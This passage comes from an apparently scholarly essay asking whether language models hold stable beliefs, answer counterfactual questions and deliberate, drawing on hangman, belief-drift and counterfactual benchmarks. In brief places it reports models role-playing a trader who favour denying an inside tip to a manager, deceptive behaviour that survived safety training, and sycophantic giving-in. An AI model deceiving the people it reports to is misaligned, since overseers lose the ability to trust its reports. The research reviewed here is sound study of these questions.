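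In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) showed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point, every run contained the same text. Since a network's state depends only on its weights and the text so far, no run could contain a choice that another lacked. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Shkolnikov argues that the differences between runs must therefore have arisen when the models answered.

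The models kept to a choice when it was in the text. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, they later gave about 99.9% of the probability to 8. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random and then added that option to the conversation, later answers matched it about 99% of the time. He uses this result to criticise earlier work by Luo and colleagues, who asked models about a secret at different points in a game and interpreted the changing answers as drifting beliefs. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the text contained no choice, but they almost disappeared when he added one. Without a choice in the text, the models had no belief about a chosen option that could drift.

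A model can still plan ahead without writing the plan down. Claude planned to end a line with "rabbit" before it began writing the line. But the rhyme and the carrot in the text pointed towards a rabbit, whereas nothing in Shkolnikov's prompt pointed to different options in different runs.

### Does hidden reasoning help?

Models that write hidden reasoning before they answer can record a choice there. But the standard chat interfaces examined in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) discard this reasoning after each turn, so a model may choose a secret word in its first turn and have no access to it in its second.

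In hangman, a host thinks of a word and a player guesses letters. Baldelli and colleagues use a proof to explain why hosting is difficult for a system that sees only the conversation. For example, suppose the letters so far are "_ a _ e", which fits both "cake" and "lane", and the player guesses K. The host must say yes if it chose "cake" and no if it chose "lane". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the system's probability of saying yes must be the same too, and it can't be sure of answering correctly for whichever word it supposedly chose. A system that chose "cake" in every game could avoid this problem without remembering anything, but its games would be predictable.

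To test this, Baldelli and his colleagues had four open-weight models host 50 games each. After four turns, they made copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model for its secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the one it had named or another that fitted the letters so far. To pass, the model had to say yes to the word it had named and no to all the others. They also ran a version in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis.

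| What the model could see | Passed at hangman | Passed at diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and its earlier hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and a short private note, rewritten each turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

So hidden reasoning makes a large difference if the system keeps it. Ready-made memory software helped little in hangman because it stored only what had appeared in the conversation, which didn't include the secret word. The lowest diagnosis results came from one model that did badly with or without its reasoning, so a model with a place to write may still not use it well.

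Huang and colleagues found that reasoning models did no better at number guessing, but their test gave those models little opportunity to do better. Each trial contained a fixed sentence saying that the model had thought of a number, followed immediately by the question, so the model had no earlier reasoning in which it could have chosen one.

Some reasoning models did much better on another of their tests, based on a magic trick. The user asks the model to think of four numbers, duplicate them, move some around, set one aside, and discard the rest until one remains. If the model follows the steps, the last number always matches the one it set aside. Models without written reasoning got a match in at most 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1 got a match in all 150 trials, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 145. But these models could have invented the four numbers at the end and worked through the trick then,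 so their success shows that they could keep track of numbers in writing, but not that they had chosen any at the start.

Huang and colleagues also asked the model to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. They attribute the contradictions to the model not having privately chosen an object, but the share of games without contradictions rose only to 21% when they told it which object to have in mind, and to 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on. Most of the contradictions must have had some other cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons themselves.

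Hangman is a better guide to the assumptions a model adopts during a deliberation than to beliefs such as that Paris is in France. It tests those beliefs poorly because the weights can supply the same answer in every turn. Suppose a model is helping Omar choose between the bridge and the tunnel, and estimates the chance of closure at 0.2. If it writes that figure in its reasoning, the figure is still available when it considers the tunnel. If it writes only that it has settled on a figure, it may use one number for the bridge and another for the tunnel, and readers couldn't tell from the text.

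### Other words

Another way to test a belief is to change the wording of the question. Sokol and colleagues describe a study in which Jared Moore and others reworded questions, translated them, and changed their format. Models were fairly consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones. We would expect roughly the same pattern from people, though models and people may not be equally consistent.

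A later experiment by Shkolnikov shows how much results can depend on wording. A model played a trader who had received an inside tip, and he measured how strongly it favoured denying this in a report to a manager. Both of his models favoured denial more when the manager didn't already know about the tip. For Gemma, the difference was 59 percentage points with a positive framing of the question and 8 with a negative one. For Qwen, it was 25 and 1. A researcher who used only one framing might have credited the models with a strong policy on what to tell managers, or with almost none.

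A system with beliefs should also change the right ones when it learns something new. The *Belief-R* test, by Bryan Wilie and colleagues, gives models a conclusion and then new evidence that may or may not undermine it. Sokol and colleagues report that the early models tested, even large ones, performed close to chance, sometimes abandoning conclusions too readily and sometimes keeping conclusions they should have dropped. A model that was merely too quick to abandon conclusions would make only the first kind of mistake, so making both suggests trouble in judging which conclusions the evidence affects. That ability is central to Brandom's account of updating.

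Minsu Kim and James Thorne tested whether models protect central facts more than peripheral ones by presenting contradictions and checking which explanations the models preferred. Sokol and colleagues call the results mixed, since models sometimes protected what looked like core beliefs but often treated all claims as equally open to revision. Sokol and colleagues' own experiment can't answer the question because it included no trivial facts for comparison. If models had given up 2 + 2 = 4 after eight turns and the height of an obscure hill after one, that would have been some evidence that they protect core beliefs.

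### Other days

Comparing conversations on different days is the strictest test of stability, because a fresh instance starts with only its weights and whatever the developer adds to the context. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracks several chatbots' scores for presidential actions and proposed reforms in the weeks before the American midterm elections. It measures drift as the average gap between a model's scores for the same item a given number of days apart.

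After 25 days, the scores that Gemini, Claude Sonnet and two settings of Claude Opus gave to presidential actions differed from their own earlier scores by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. Most of this gap appeared within a day, and it grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days, which looks more like scatter around a steady position than gradual change. These models' scores generally differed more from other models' scores on the same day, by 0.67 to 0.88 points, although the two Opus settings differed from each other by only 0.38.

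Mistral's drift reached 1.0 because the company changed the underlying system during the experiment. A user who thought of "Mistral" as one assistant with one set of political opinions would have seen those opinions change with no event in the world to explain it.

Chalmers doubts that the model can hold beliefs, partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. These results are some evidence against this doubt, since the conversations had the model in common. But repeating the same items tests only one kind of variation. A model could give a steady score every day and still change it after ten rounds of debate, as GPT-5 did with more than half of its answers.

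### Why the answers change

A model that has just declared the Earth flat will normally call it round in the next conversation, and each model has default political opinions that reappear in new conversations for weeks. Something in the weights keeps producing these answers. This is some evidence against explaining the instability by saying that models have no beliefs and produce whatever best fits the text so far. A sceptic can reply that a persistent tendency to output a sentence isn't a belief, but that objection no longer rests on instability.

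Whether a belief has been lost also depends on what is supposed to hold it. When an instance gives in and stops calling the Earth round, the weights don't change, so the model is still disposed to call the Earth round in any new conversation. If anything has lost a belief, it is the instance or the character it is presenting.

A trained tendency to agree explains why appeals to friendship worked so well in October 2025. It may also explain why they worked less well a few months later, since OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic has tested its models for sycophancy over several turns. Sokol and colleagues point out that this doesn't show what caused the difference. A tendency to agree with the user also doesn't explain well the changes that Geng and colleagues found after models did some reading, because nobody was asking the model to take a side. The later models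 in the core beliefs study gave way mainly to arguments. They kept the claim while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they ran out, so they seem to defer to arguments as much as to people.

Another possibility is that the conversation changes the character but not the underlying knowledge. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines this by replaying scripted conversations and measuring, at different points, how strongly the model's activations represent various answers as factual. In one conversation, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The measurements stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation, so that the activations now represented the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

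We might expect this if the model tracked what its current character accepts while its general knowledge stayed intact. The finding also makes it harder to show that a model playing along with a false claim still represents it as false internally, because the internal signal had changed too on the relevant questions. That signal may have tracked what the character would say rather than what is true, which is a general difficulty with truth probes.

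The remaining explanation is that models have beliefs but hold them weakly. Training can produce lasting dispositions. Shkolnikov mentions experiments in which researchers trained models to behave deceptively and the behaviour survived later safety training. But that behaviour was a habit, and a belief should also support conclusions that nobody trained the model to draw.

Implanted beliefs like those in Cooney's models could help show whether models hold on to a claim under pressure because other answers depend on it. Researchers could train one model on a false claim that would affect many others, such as a different boiling point for water, and another on a false claim with few consequences. They could then apply the same pressure to both and check whether related answers had changed as well. If the two claims proved equally resistant, resistance would reflect how thoroughly a model had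 been trained on a claim rather than how much depended on it. For a similar reason, Sokol and colleagues think the resistance of newer models would be more significant if it extended to facts they hadn't been trained to defend and kinds of pressure they hadn't been trained to resist. They don't think it matters whether a commitment comes from pre-training or post-training, as long as it plays the right role.

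Goldstein and Levinstein, who think belief depends largely on stability, find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. It would help to know how stable people are on the same tests. Sokol and colleagues didn't test their script on people, so their study can't show that models are less steadfast than people. They predict that more people would concede the argument but keep the belief, which none of the tested models did at the point where it gave way. They also expect that people who changed their minds would do so for reasons that varied from person to person, whereas the same moves worked across models. A fair comparison would also have to account for people's freedom to end the conversation, which most would probably do well before the twentieth turn.

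## How well do language models answer counterfactual questions?

Language models might be good at working out how things could have gone differently even if they can't keep a secret word in mind through a game of hangman. Researchers have tested this ability with thousands of counterfactual questions. Tiehen thinks language models can't understand causes at all, which would be a reason to distrust good scores on such tests.

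### Tiehen's argument from causes

Tiehen is mainly interested in speech acts such as asserting, requesting and praying. He argues that language models can't perform them, using three premises.

1. A system can't learn about causes from non-causal data alone, and standard language models learn from nothing else.
2. To understand minds, a system needs a causal theory of them (a "theory of mind"), with claims such as "Fear causes flight behavior".
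3. To perform a speech act, a speaker must intend to affect what somebody thinks or does, partly by getting that person to recognise the intention.

Suppose a church uses a chatbot to handle prayer requests, and it outputs "Please God, make it rain" at the right times. On Tiehen's view, the chatbot still wouldn't be praying, because it has no idea that anyone might hear. He takes no position on whether models have intentions, and denies only that they have intentions about minds. He also acknowledges that philosophers disagree about what speech acts require. Some hold that an assertion only expresses a belief, which a speaker might do without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

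Premise 1 matters most here, because a system that couldn't learn what causes what could hardly work out what would have happened to Ana on the bus. Tiehen takes the premise from Pearl, who likes to quote the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "No causes in, no causes out". Tiehen defends it with the church records from Murcia, which can't show whether prayer causes rain or drought causes both. More records of the same kind wouldn't settle this, so a learner has to start with some causal assumptions.

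That is a good argument about church records, but most text isn't like them. People write about what they did and what happened next, in reports of drug trials, repair manuals, and complaints about bread made without yeast. The economists' conclusion about Murcia is also in print, so a reader can learn it without analysing rainfall data, just as most people learned second-hand what causes malaria. A model learns statistical associations between words, but many of those words describe interventions.

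Tiehen could reply that nobody can learn from the sentence "Droughts cause prayer" without already understanding "cause". He makes a similar point about teaching a machine the word "pain". We could define pain by its causes and effects, but only for a machine that already understood causation. This is a serious reply, but it shifts the argument from Pearl's point about which data support which hypotheses to the question of how words get their meaning. An inferentialist would say that understanding "cause" consists in reasoning with it properly.

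Data from different places can also reveal more than a single set of records. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) cites work showing that causal structure can be recovered from data from several domains. Suppose we had records from a region where droughts don't tend to end in rain, and people there prayed during droughts but no extra rain followed. We would then have a reason to doubt that prayer was bringing the rain in Murcia. We would still need the modest assumption that prayer works in much the same way everywhere, so Cartwright's slogan still holds.

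Finally, some training supplies causal information directly. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for correctly answering counterfactual questions about computer programs. They calculated the correct answers by running the programs. Pearl's argument doesn't cover a model trained like this, because the training data aren't purely associational. Premise 1 may be true of a system that learns only from passive observations, but today's language models don't fit that description well.

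In one study, GPT-4 correctly answered 93% of questions about six layers of belief and desire, compared with 82% for adults. Tiehen also argues that a model could do well on such tests without understanding minds. Other people's pain is hidden, so we have to infer it, but a model can find the word "pain" in text and learn that "crying" tends to appear near it without inferring a hidden cause. He adds that if models understood minds, we should see them lying, pleading and threatening to get what they want. Shkolnikov's experiment with the inside tip produced something a little like this, but he had set up the situation himself.

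Word associations could also explain how models answer counterfactual questions. To rule this out, researchers need questions that a model can't answer from familiar text.

### Number bases and nonsense words

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, an influential early study from 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed a rule in familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to do arithmetic in an unusual number base. In ordinary arithmetic, 15 + 26 is 41, but in base 9, where the left digit counts nines instead of tens, it is 42. Models did worse under the changed rules, which suggested that some of their success on the ordinary versions came from familiarity.

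Vashishtha and colleagues point out that tasks like this are counterfactual only in a loose sense. The model doesn't have to work out what would have happened on a particular occasion. It can treat the sum as a new problem with its own rules, as a pupil would in a lesson on number bases. The low scores are also out of date. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reused problems of this kind in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, and GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100 on the final answers.

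*CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions about chains of five to nine events. The events have made-up names such as "Ziklo", to remove all familiar content. A shortened example might be "Ziklo causes Blaff, and Blaff causes Trune. Would Trune occur without Ziklo?" Half the correct answers are yes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Plain question | With instructions to analyse the causes step by step |
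|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6% | 49.1% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform. Chen and colleagues say that the step-by-step instructions made little difference to most models, but in their own results seven of the ten models improved, GPT-4o by 23 points. With a more detailed procedure that included checking each step, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached about 90%, so it doesn't entirely lack the ability. Chen and colleagues also examined the mistakes that remained under the simpler instructions and found that 86% occurred while the model was working out the consequences, after it had correctly identified what caused what.

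Some of the difficulty may lie in the questions. "Ziklo causes Blaff" leaves open whether something else could cause Blaff, so strictly we can't tell whether Blaff would occur without Ziklo. To give a definite answer, a model has to assume that each event can't occur without its stated causes.

The nonsense words also limit what the test can show about commitments. They stop a model from relying on what it has read, but they make its standing beliefs irrelevant too, because everything it needs is in the prompt. A perfect score would show that it can follow a chain of stated premises, which someone with no settled opinions could also do.

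### A hidden number

The questions about Ziklo mostly skip Pearl's first step, inferring the hidden facts. Vashishtha and colleagues made it unavoidable by asking about programs that use a number the model can't see. One of their programs takes an input x and picks a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. It then follows these rules:

- If x is more than 15 and r is less than 5, return x + r.
- If x is more than 15 and r is 5 or more, return r × x.
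- If x is 15 or less, return r − x.

Suppose the program ran with x = 20 and returned 23. What would it have returned if x had been 10 and r had been the same?

1. Infer r. If r had been 5 or more, the program would have returned at least 100. So it added r to 20, and r was 3.
2. Change x to 10, and keep r at 3.
3. Predict. Since 10 is less than 15, the program returns 3 − 10, which is −7.

Rerunning the program with x = 10 would produce a new value of r, and an answer anywhere from −8 to −2. To see how much the hidden number matters, Vashishtha and colleagues also asked an easier version of each question, in which they told the model the value of r. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini got almost all of the easier versions right. The table shows how often models gave exactly the right answer when r was hidden. Some questions had several possible answers because more than one value of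 r fitted what had happened, and the model had to find them all.

| Model | Short programs | Longer programs | Several hidden numbers | Programs with "while" loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 42% | 4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 61% | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 76% | 90% | 42% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning | 59% | 42% | 23% | 2% |
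| Qwen2.5 7B, trained by rewarding correct answers | 68% | 58% | 36% | 8% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The last three rows are more informative about what training can do. Both kinds of training, imitation and rewarding correct answers, used only short programs. Imitation helped most with programs similar to those used in training, and didn't help with programs that had loops. Rewarding correct answers helped with every kind of program, and also with word problems about things like the cost of a party with an unknown service fee. The improvement on word problems suggests that the model had done more than memorise patterns in short programs.

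Vashishtha and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and found that it usually went wrong at the first step. Some models tried every possible value of r. Others got lost in needless distinctions, or picked a value because the problem looked too hard. Trying every value seems sensible, though, when r can only be one of the seven whole numbers from 2 to 8.

A model that writes "assume r = 3" and uses 3 throughout is stable, but it still fails because the value is arbitrary and unrelated to what happened. Omar would make the same mistake if he made up a chance of closure and then used it consistently for both routes.

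### Making the change and following it through

According to *Better Think Thrice* (2026), answering a counterfactual question requires a model to recognise that the question is about an altered situation and to infer what follows from the alteration. Yang and colleagues tested these abilities separately, along with the ability to identify the relevant factors and say which affects which. They used seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 11 sets of problems involving text, images, mathematics and code. At each stage they gave the model the correct answers to the earlier stages, so that a mistake at one stage wouldn't cause mistakes at later ones.

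Models were generally good at recognising what the question changed and, once they knew what the factors were, at saying which affect which. They were worse at working out the consequences. Yang and colleagues scored these answers using F1, scaled here from 0 to 100, which penalises both wrong and missing items. Across the 11 sets, GPT-5 scored between 69 and 88 on final outcomes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 47 and 75.

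These scores may partly measure how closely a model's answers match the way the question writers think. In one question, a person collapses while running a marathon, and the model has to say what links the running to the collapse. The expected answer is dehydration. With one prompting method, models suggested overexertion instead. Yang and colleagues describe this as overthinking, but many people would say overexertion is the better answer.

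Still, Chen's questions about made-up events point to the same weakness, and their answers don't depend on anyone's opinion about marathons. In both studies, models usually understood what they had to suppose but made mistakes in drawing conclusions from it. Such mistakes are weak evidence about commitment, since a person with firm beliefs can also make mistakes in a long calculation.

### When the premises are false

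Answering a counterfactual question often requires setting aside something one knows. For example, if all pigs are birds and all birds have feathers, it follows that all pigs have feathers, even though pigs aren't birds. Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested whether models could reason from premises like these. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, logical problems from six collections and told them to rely only on the premises. Some of the problems' conclusions agreed with known facts and others contradicted them.

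On average, the models got 72% right when the problem agreed with the facts and 58% when it didn't. The gap depended on the form of the argument and didn't widen with longer arguments. Models had little trouble with "if A then B; A; so B", even when B was false, but for "A or B; not A; so B", the gap was about 32 points. Truth probes also performed poorly with "not", so negation may be a more general weakness of the models of that period.

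People also tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call "belief bias". Joishy and colleagues suspected that models, like people, might do better if they first identified any conflict between whether a conclusion is believable and whether it follows. They therefore asked each model whether the conclusion was believable, and only then whether it followed. This halved the gap from 14 points to 7, but the benefit disappeared when they put both questions in a single prompt. They think the separate step helps a model keep background knowledge apart from the argument's assumptions, but it isn't obvious why a model couldn't do this within one answer.

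This failure is the most informative one about standing beliefs, and surprisingly it is evidence that models have something like them. Nobody asked these models whether pigs are birds, and they were told to ignore the facts, but something they had learned in training still affected their reasoning, as a standing belief would. The models lacked the ability to suppose something without letting their beliefs interfere.

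Familiarity alone doesn't easily explain why asking about believability first helped. "All cats are felines" may be a more familiar string of words than "all felines are cats", and models may handle familiar strings better, but asking about believability didn't make the unfamiliar sentence any more familiar.

### Keeping the rest of the story

In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues tested more recent models on a task closer to everyday counterfactual thinking. They wrote 2,377 short stories and asked models to rewrite each one as it would have gone if something had been different. In one story, Professor Vance notices that the night sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on his way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. The models had to rewrite the story as it would have gone if he had listened to classical music that night.

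The clouds would still have come, because music doesn't affect the weather, but Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a version in which the sky stayed clear. It treated a coincidence as a cause. Someone who concluded from the Murcia records that a prayer tonight would bring rain tomorrow would make the same mistake. Tiehen could fairly cite Gemini's mistake as the kind he would expect.

In another story, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone on a scan and schedules surgery. When asked what would have happened if the surgeon had recommended physiotherapy, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a story in which the bone wasn't broken. Raghavan and colleagues wanted an answer in which the bone was still broken and the surgeon's decision baffled the staff.

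The three flagship models, from the spring of 2026, all scored a little over 50%.

| Model | Stories rewritten correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.4% |
| Gemma 27B (a much smaller model) | 48.5% |
| Llama 3 8B (smaller still) | 33.6% |

Each story comes with a list of criteria, and a rewrite is correct only if it meets all of them. If a story had three criteria and a model met each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would get only about 55% of such stories right. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models tested, also marked the rewrites. This might have given it an advantage, though it came last of the three flagship models. Three human experts largely agreed with its marks.

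The most common mistake was to change something that the supposition wouldn't have affected, as in the stories about the comet and the fracture. Failing to change something that should have changed was generally less common. Larger models were better than smaller ones at keeping unstated facts the same. The wording of the question and the subject of the story made almost no difference.

This kind of failure bears directly on the weakest form of stability, which requires a reasoner to keep the same background while she considers an alternative. No sensible reading of the comet story has the music clearing the sky, but the fracture story has a reasonable second reading, of the kind Lewis called back-tracking. A competent surgeon wouldn't recommend physiotherapy for a broken thigh bone, so if he had recommended it, there would have to have been no fracture. Someone asked to rewrite the story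 might well prefer this reading because it keeps the surgeon competent.

If Claude's answer was back-tracking, the model gave up its belief in the fracture to keep its belief that surgeons generally treat patients properly, rather than losing track of the fracture. That is a poor way to answer the question Raghavan and colleagues meant to ask, but it is different from Omar's estimate changing for no reason. A follow-up could test which happened by adding "he had seen the same scan" to the question. If the model had only chosen the back-tracking reading, it should then keep the fracture.

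*The Illusion of What If* (2026) also suggests that open-ended questions remain difficult. It tested six models on the long-term consequences of imagined changes. GPT-5.5 came first and Claude Opus 4.7 second, but all six were "far from perfect". They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine what follows. Some models covered the relevant outcomes of a change but did not coherently explain how the change would lead to them.

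### Right answers without standing beliefs

Even if a future model answered all these questions correctly, that wouldn't establish that it has stable background beliefs, though it would seem to need them to work out what follows from each supposition. The experiment by Miller and colleagues shows why.

In one study, researchers trained small networks from scratch only on numbers. Each sequence contained pairs of numbers, x and y, related by y = βx + u, where β stayed the same throughout the sequence and u was a hidden quantity that differed from pair to pair. The network saw up to a few dozen pairs and then had to predict what y would have been in one of them if x had been different.

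Say β is 2, and the pair is x = 3 and y = 7. Then u must be 7 − 2 × 3, which is 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1, which is 11. But there is a shortcut that never mentions u:

new y = old y + β × (new x − old x)

This gives 7 + 2 × (5 − 3), which is again 11. Miller and colleagues prove that a similar calculation works for any rule that lets us recover the hidden quantity from what we observe. Answering the counterfactual question then only requires transforming numbers already in the prompt.

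The networks became accurate when given enough examples. The best was a 12-layer network of the same general type as a large language model, but far smaller. Networks trained on more varied sequences did better, including on sequences unlike those in training. Networks with neither attention layers nor another way to pass information between positions failed, because they had no access to the earlier numbers when answering.

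Each sequence could have its own β, so the weights couldn't store the particular facts that an answer depended on. A network got those facts from the prompt and didn't need them afterwards. It had a lasting skill, like the sense of how rocks roll in Williamson's example, but no standing beliefs about the case. These networks processed only numbers, and a chatbot might work differently. But their success shows that a system can pass a genuine test of counterfactual prediction using only a lasting skill and the information in its prompt.

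Some questions do require facts that the text doesn't supply. In one of the stories by Raghavan and colleagues, rain makes a field too wet for Timmy's football practice. If he had been due to play badminton instead, the practice would have gone ahead, because people usually play badminton indoors. The story doesn't mention this, so a model has to get it from its weights. The models misled by pigs and birds also seem to have relied on stored facts, even when they shouldn't have.

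But a model could get the badminton question right because "badminton" and "indoors" often appear together, without having a belief that it would use anywhere else. One correct answer can't rule this out. We would need to test whether the model uses the same piece of knowledge under many different suppositions, and what happens to its answers when that knowledge changes.

Suppose researchers train a model on documents about Omar's town that say the bridge closes in high winds. The documents contain no counterfactuals about the bridge. In a fresh conversation, the researchers explain that Omar drove over the bridge yesterday in calm weather, and give the travel times for both routes when the bridge is open and when it is closed. They don't mention what closes it. Then they ask three questions:

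- How long would the drive have taken if it had been windy?
- Would the tunnel have been quicker in that case?
- How long would the drive have taken if it had been foggy?

With the times from the earlier example, the answers are 60 minutes, yes (because the tunnel would have taken 45), and 20 minutes. The researchers then retrain the model on documents saying that the bridge closes in fog and stays open in wind, so the answers should become 20 minutes, no, and 60 minutes. For comparison, they ask the same questions of a model that never saw the documents but has the relevant fact in its prompt.

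If a model does well only when the fact is in the prompt, its success, like that of Miller's networks, isn't evidence about whether it has standing beliefs. If it can say when the bridge closes but gets the counterfactuals wrong, it has stored a sentence that doesn't guide its inferences. If all three answers change together after retraining, in new conversations and different words, while answers about other towns stay the same, then something in the weights functions as a standing belief. If only some of the answers change, that would suggest a collection of separate associations, as we would expect from Tiehen's explanation.

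## Do language models decide by comparing alternatives?

A model might work out that Omar's drive would take 28 minutes over the bridge and 37 through the tunnel, and then recommend the bridge. But if it would have recommended the bridge whatever figures it had written, because Omar mentioned that route first, then it wasn't deliberating, even though both figures are right.

A model is deliberating only if its recommendation depends on its comparison of the alternatives. Some philosophers would require more, because one thought can affect another without being a reason for it.

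### Taking premises to support a conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) imagines waking up and remembering that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. According to Boghossian's "Taking Condition", a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. It isn't enough for one thought to cause another. A depressive's thought that he is having fun may regularly cause him to think about how much suffering there is in the world, but he hasn't inferred the second thought from the first.

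Boghossian sets aside reasoning about what to do, but his condition extends naturally to Ana's choice. She would have to see the bus's lateness as a reason to take the train, and take the train for that reason. A model would fail this test if writing "37 minutes" merely made "bridge" more likely to be the next word.

But "taking" is hard to define. If it is a belief about premises and conclusions, it seems too sophisticated for children, who can clearly reason. In an example from Boghossian, a boy called Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. We could instead credit Luke with a simpler belief, that if his premises are true then Drew is behind the hedge. But if that belief is another premise, Luke has to infer something from it too,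 and we need a further belief to explain that inference.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say in *Inferential Transitions* that Boghossian ends up treating rule-following as a basic relation that can't be analysed. In later work, Boghossian acknowledges that quick inferences like the one about rain don't seem to involve a state of taking. If we can't find this state in someone who concludes that the streets are wet, we can conclude little from failing to find it in a network.

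### Rules and associations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that inference can be fast, automatic and unconscious. On their account, someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will, other things being equal, go on to think that Bertha is a cow. This counts as inference because it depends on the structure of the thought, so the same step would work for a red bus. This "bare inferential transition", as they call it, requires representations with sentence-like parts and a logical rule built into how the system works.

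They cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The researchers then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to be noticed consciously, and this made people quicker to process q. Flashing q didn't make them quicker to process p, although the sentence had mentioned both. A mere association between p and q should have sped up processing in both directions.

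Associations also respond to evidence differently than inferences do. If you learned that bananas were really red and that you had been the victim of a prank, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But to break the association between bananas and yellow, you would have to repeatedly encounter one without the other.

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, makes a similar distinction without requiring sentence-like thoughts. A basic neural network learns to give particular outputs for particular inputs, such as "train" for some pictures and "cherry" for others. What it does with trains has almost no bearing on what it should do with cherries. Shea calls this "content-specific" computation. The other kind of computation applies the same procedure whatever the inputs are about. He thinks human thought combines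 the two.

A model that had learned to recommend the train whenever a prompt mentioned a storm would be using content-specific computation. To choose between options it had never encountered, it would need a general procedure, such as comparing any two journey times and choosing the shorter.

There is some evidence that networks like these can learn general procedures. Millière and Buckner describe a network trained to look up variables in simple programs, where the value of c might depend on b, and the value of b on a. It used shortcuts at first but eventually learned a method that worked for any variables and values, and interventions on the network confirmed this. Another study found that language models have a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that conflicting knowledge about the world can override it.

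For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, whether that mechanism counts as inference depends on what overrides it. If a separate process interrupts it, they would call the result a performance error, and the rule would still be built in. But they also hold that beliefs can't switch off a built-in rule. So if the model rejects a valid conclusion about flying pigs because it believes pigs don't fly, it doesn't have the rule in the way they require.

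A system that made every inference by a general rule might still choose out of habit. So these accounts help us understand the steps of a deliberation, but we need other evidence to tell whether those steps lead to the choice.

### Looking ahead

Some programs compare alternatives by design. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses the rules of the game to search a tree of possible continuations. Language models have no such search built in, although they might learn something similar in training.

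Millière and Buckner see no evidence that the network trained on Othello plays out several sequences of moves to find the best one. But they cite a study in which a network trained on chess had learned to look several moves ahead, and others that found similar mechanisms in language models playing text-based games. Looking ahead is closer to deliberation than reacting to the current board is. However, a system could look many moves ahead along one path without comparing it with another. The rats at the fork also show that representing both paths doesn't guarantee that the comparison controls the choice.

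### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could give a comparison the stability it needs, because the model can refer back to a written assumption, as it could to the secret word in the hangman experiment. But hangman only requires the model to find a word it wrote earlier, while here its recommendation has to follow from a comparison.

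Millière and Buckner point out that when a person works through a proof on paper, each written step is a key part of what she uses to work out the next. They warn that this needn't be true of language models, which can give right answers when their written steps are invalid. They also cite 2025 work by Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, in which models sometimes did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

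Nonsense might help because writing more text gives a model more computation before it answers. If so, the answer could depend on the text without depending on what it appears to say. But these results don't show that the content of ordinary written reasoning has no effect on the answer. Training on nonsense shows what a network can learn to do without meaningful steps, and a model trained on meaningful ones may well use them. A model that gives a right answer after a wrong step may also have corrected the error without writing the correction down, like a pupil who writes 7 × 8 = 54 and then carries on with 56.

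Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, are more sceptical. They think that a model asked to "think step by step" mimics the form of human reasoning that tends to accompany correct solutions in its training text. They contrast this with someone who finds her laptop missing and footprints by the window. She considers whether a burglar took it or a friend borrowed it, and accepts the explanation that best fits the facts. On their view, a model can generate plausible explanations but doesn't test them against reality.

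This may be right about where the text comes from, but a model that learned to write comparisons by imitation could still use them to choose. Similarly, a pupil can copy the layout of long division without understanding it and still get the answer by division, provided each digit she writes depends on the ones before.

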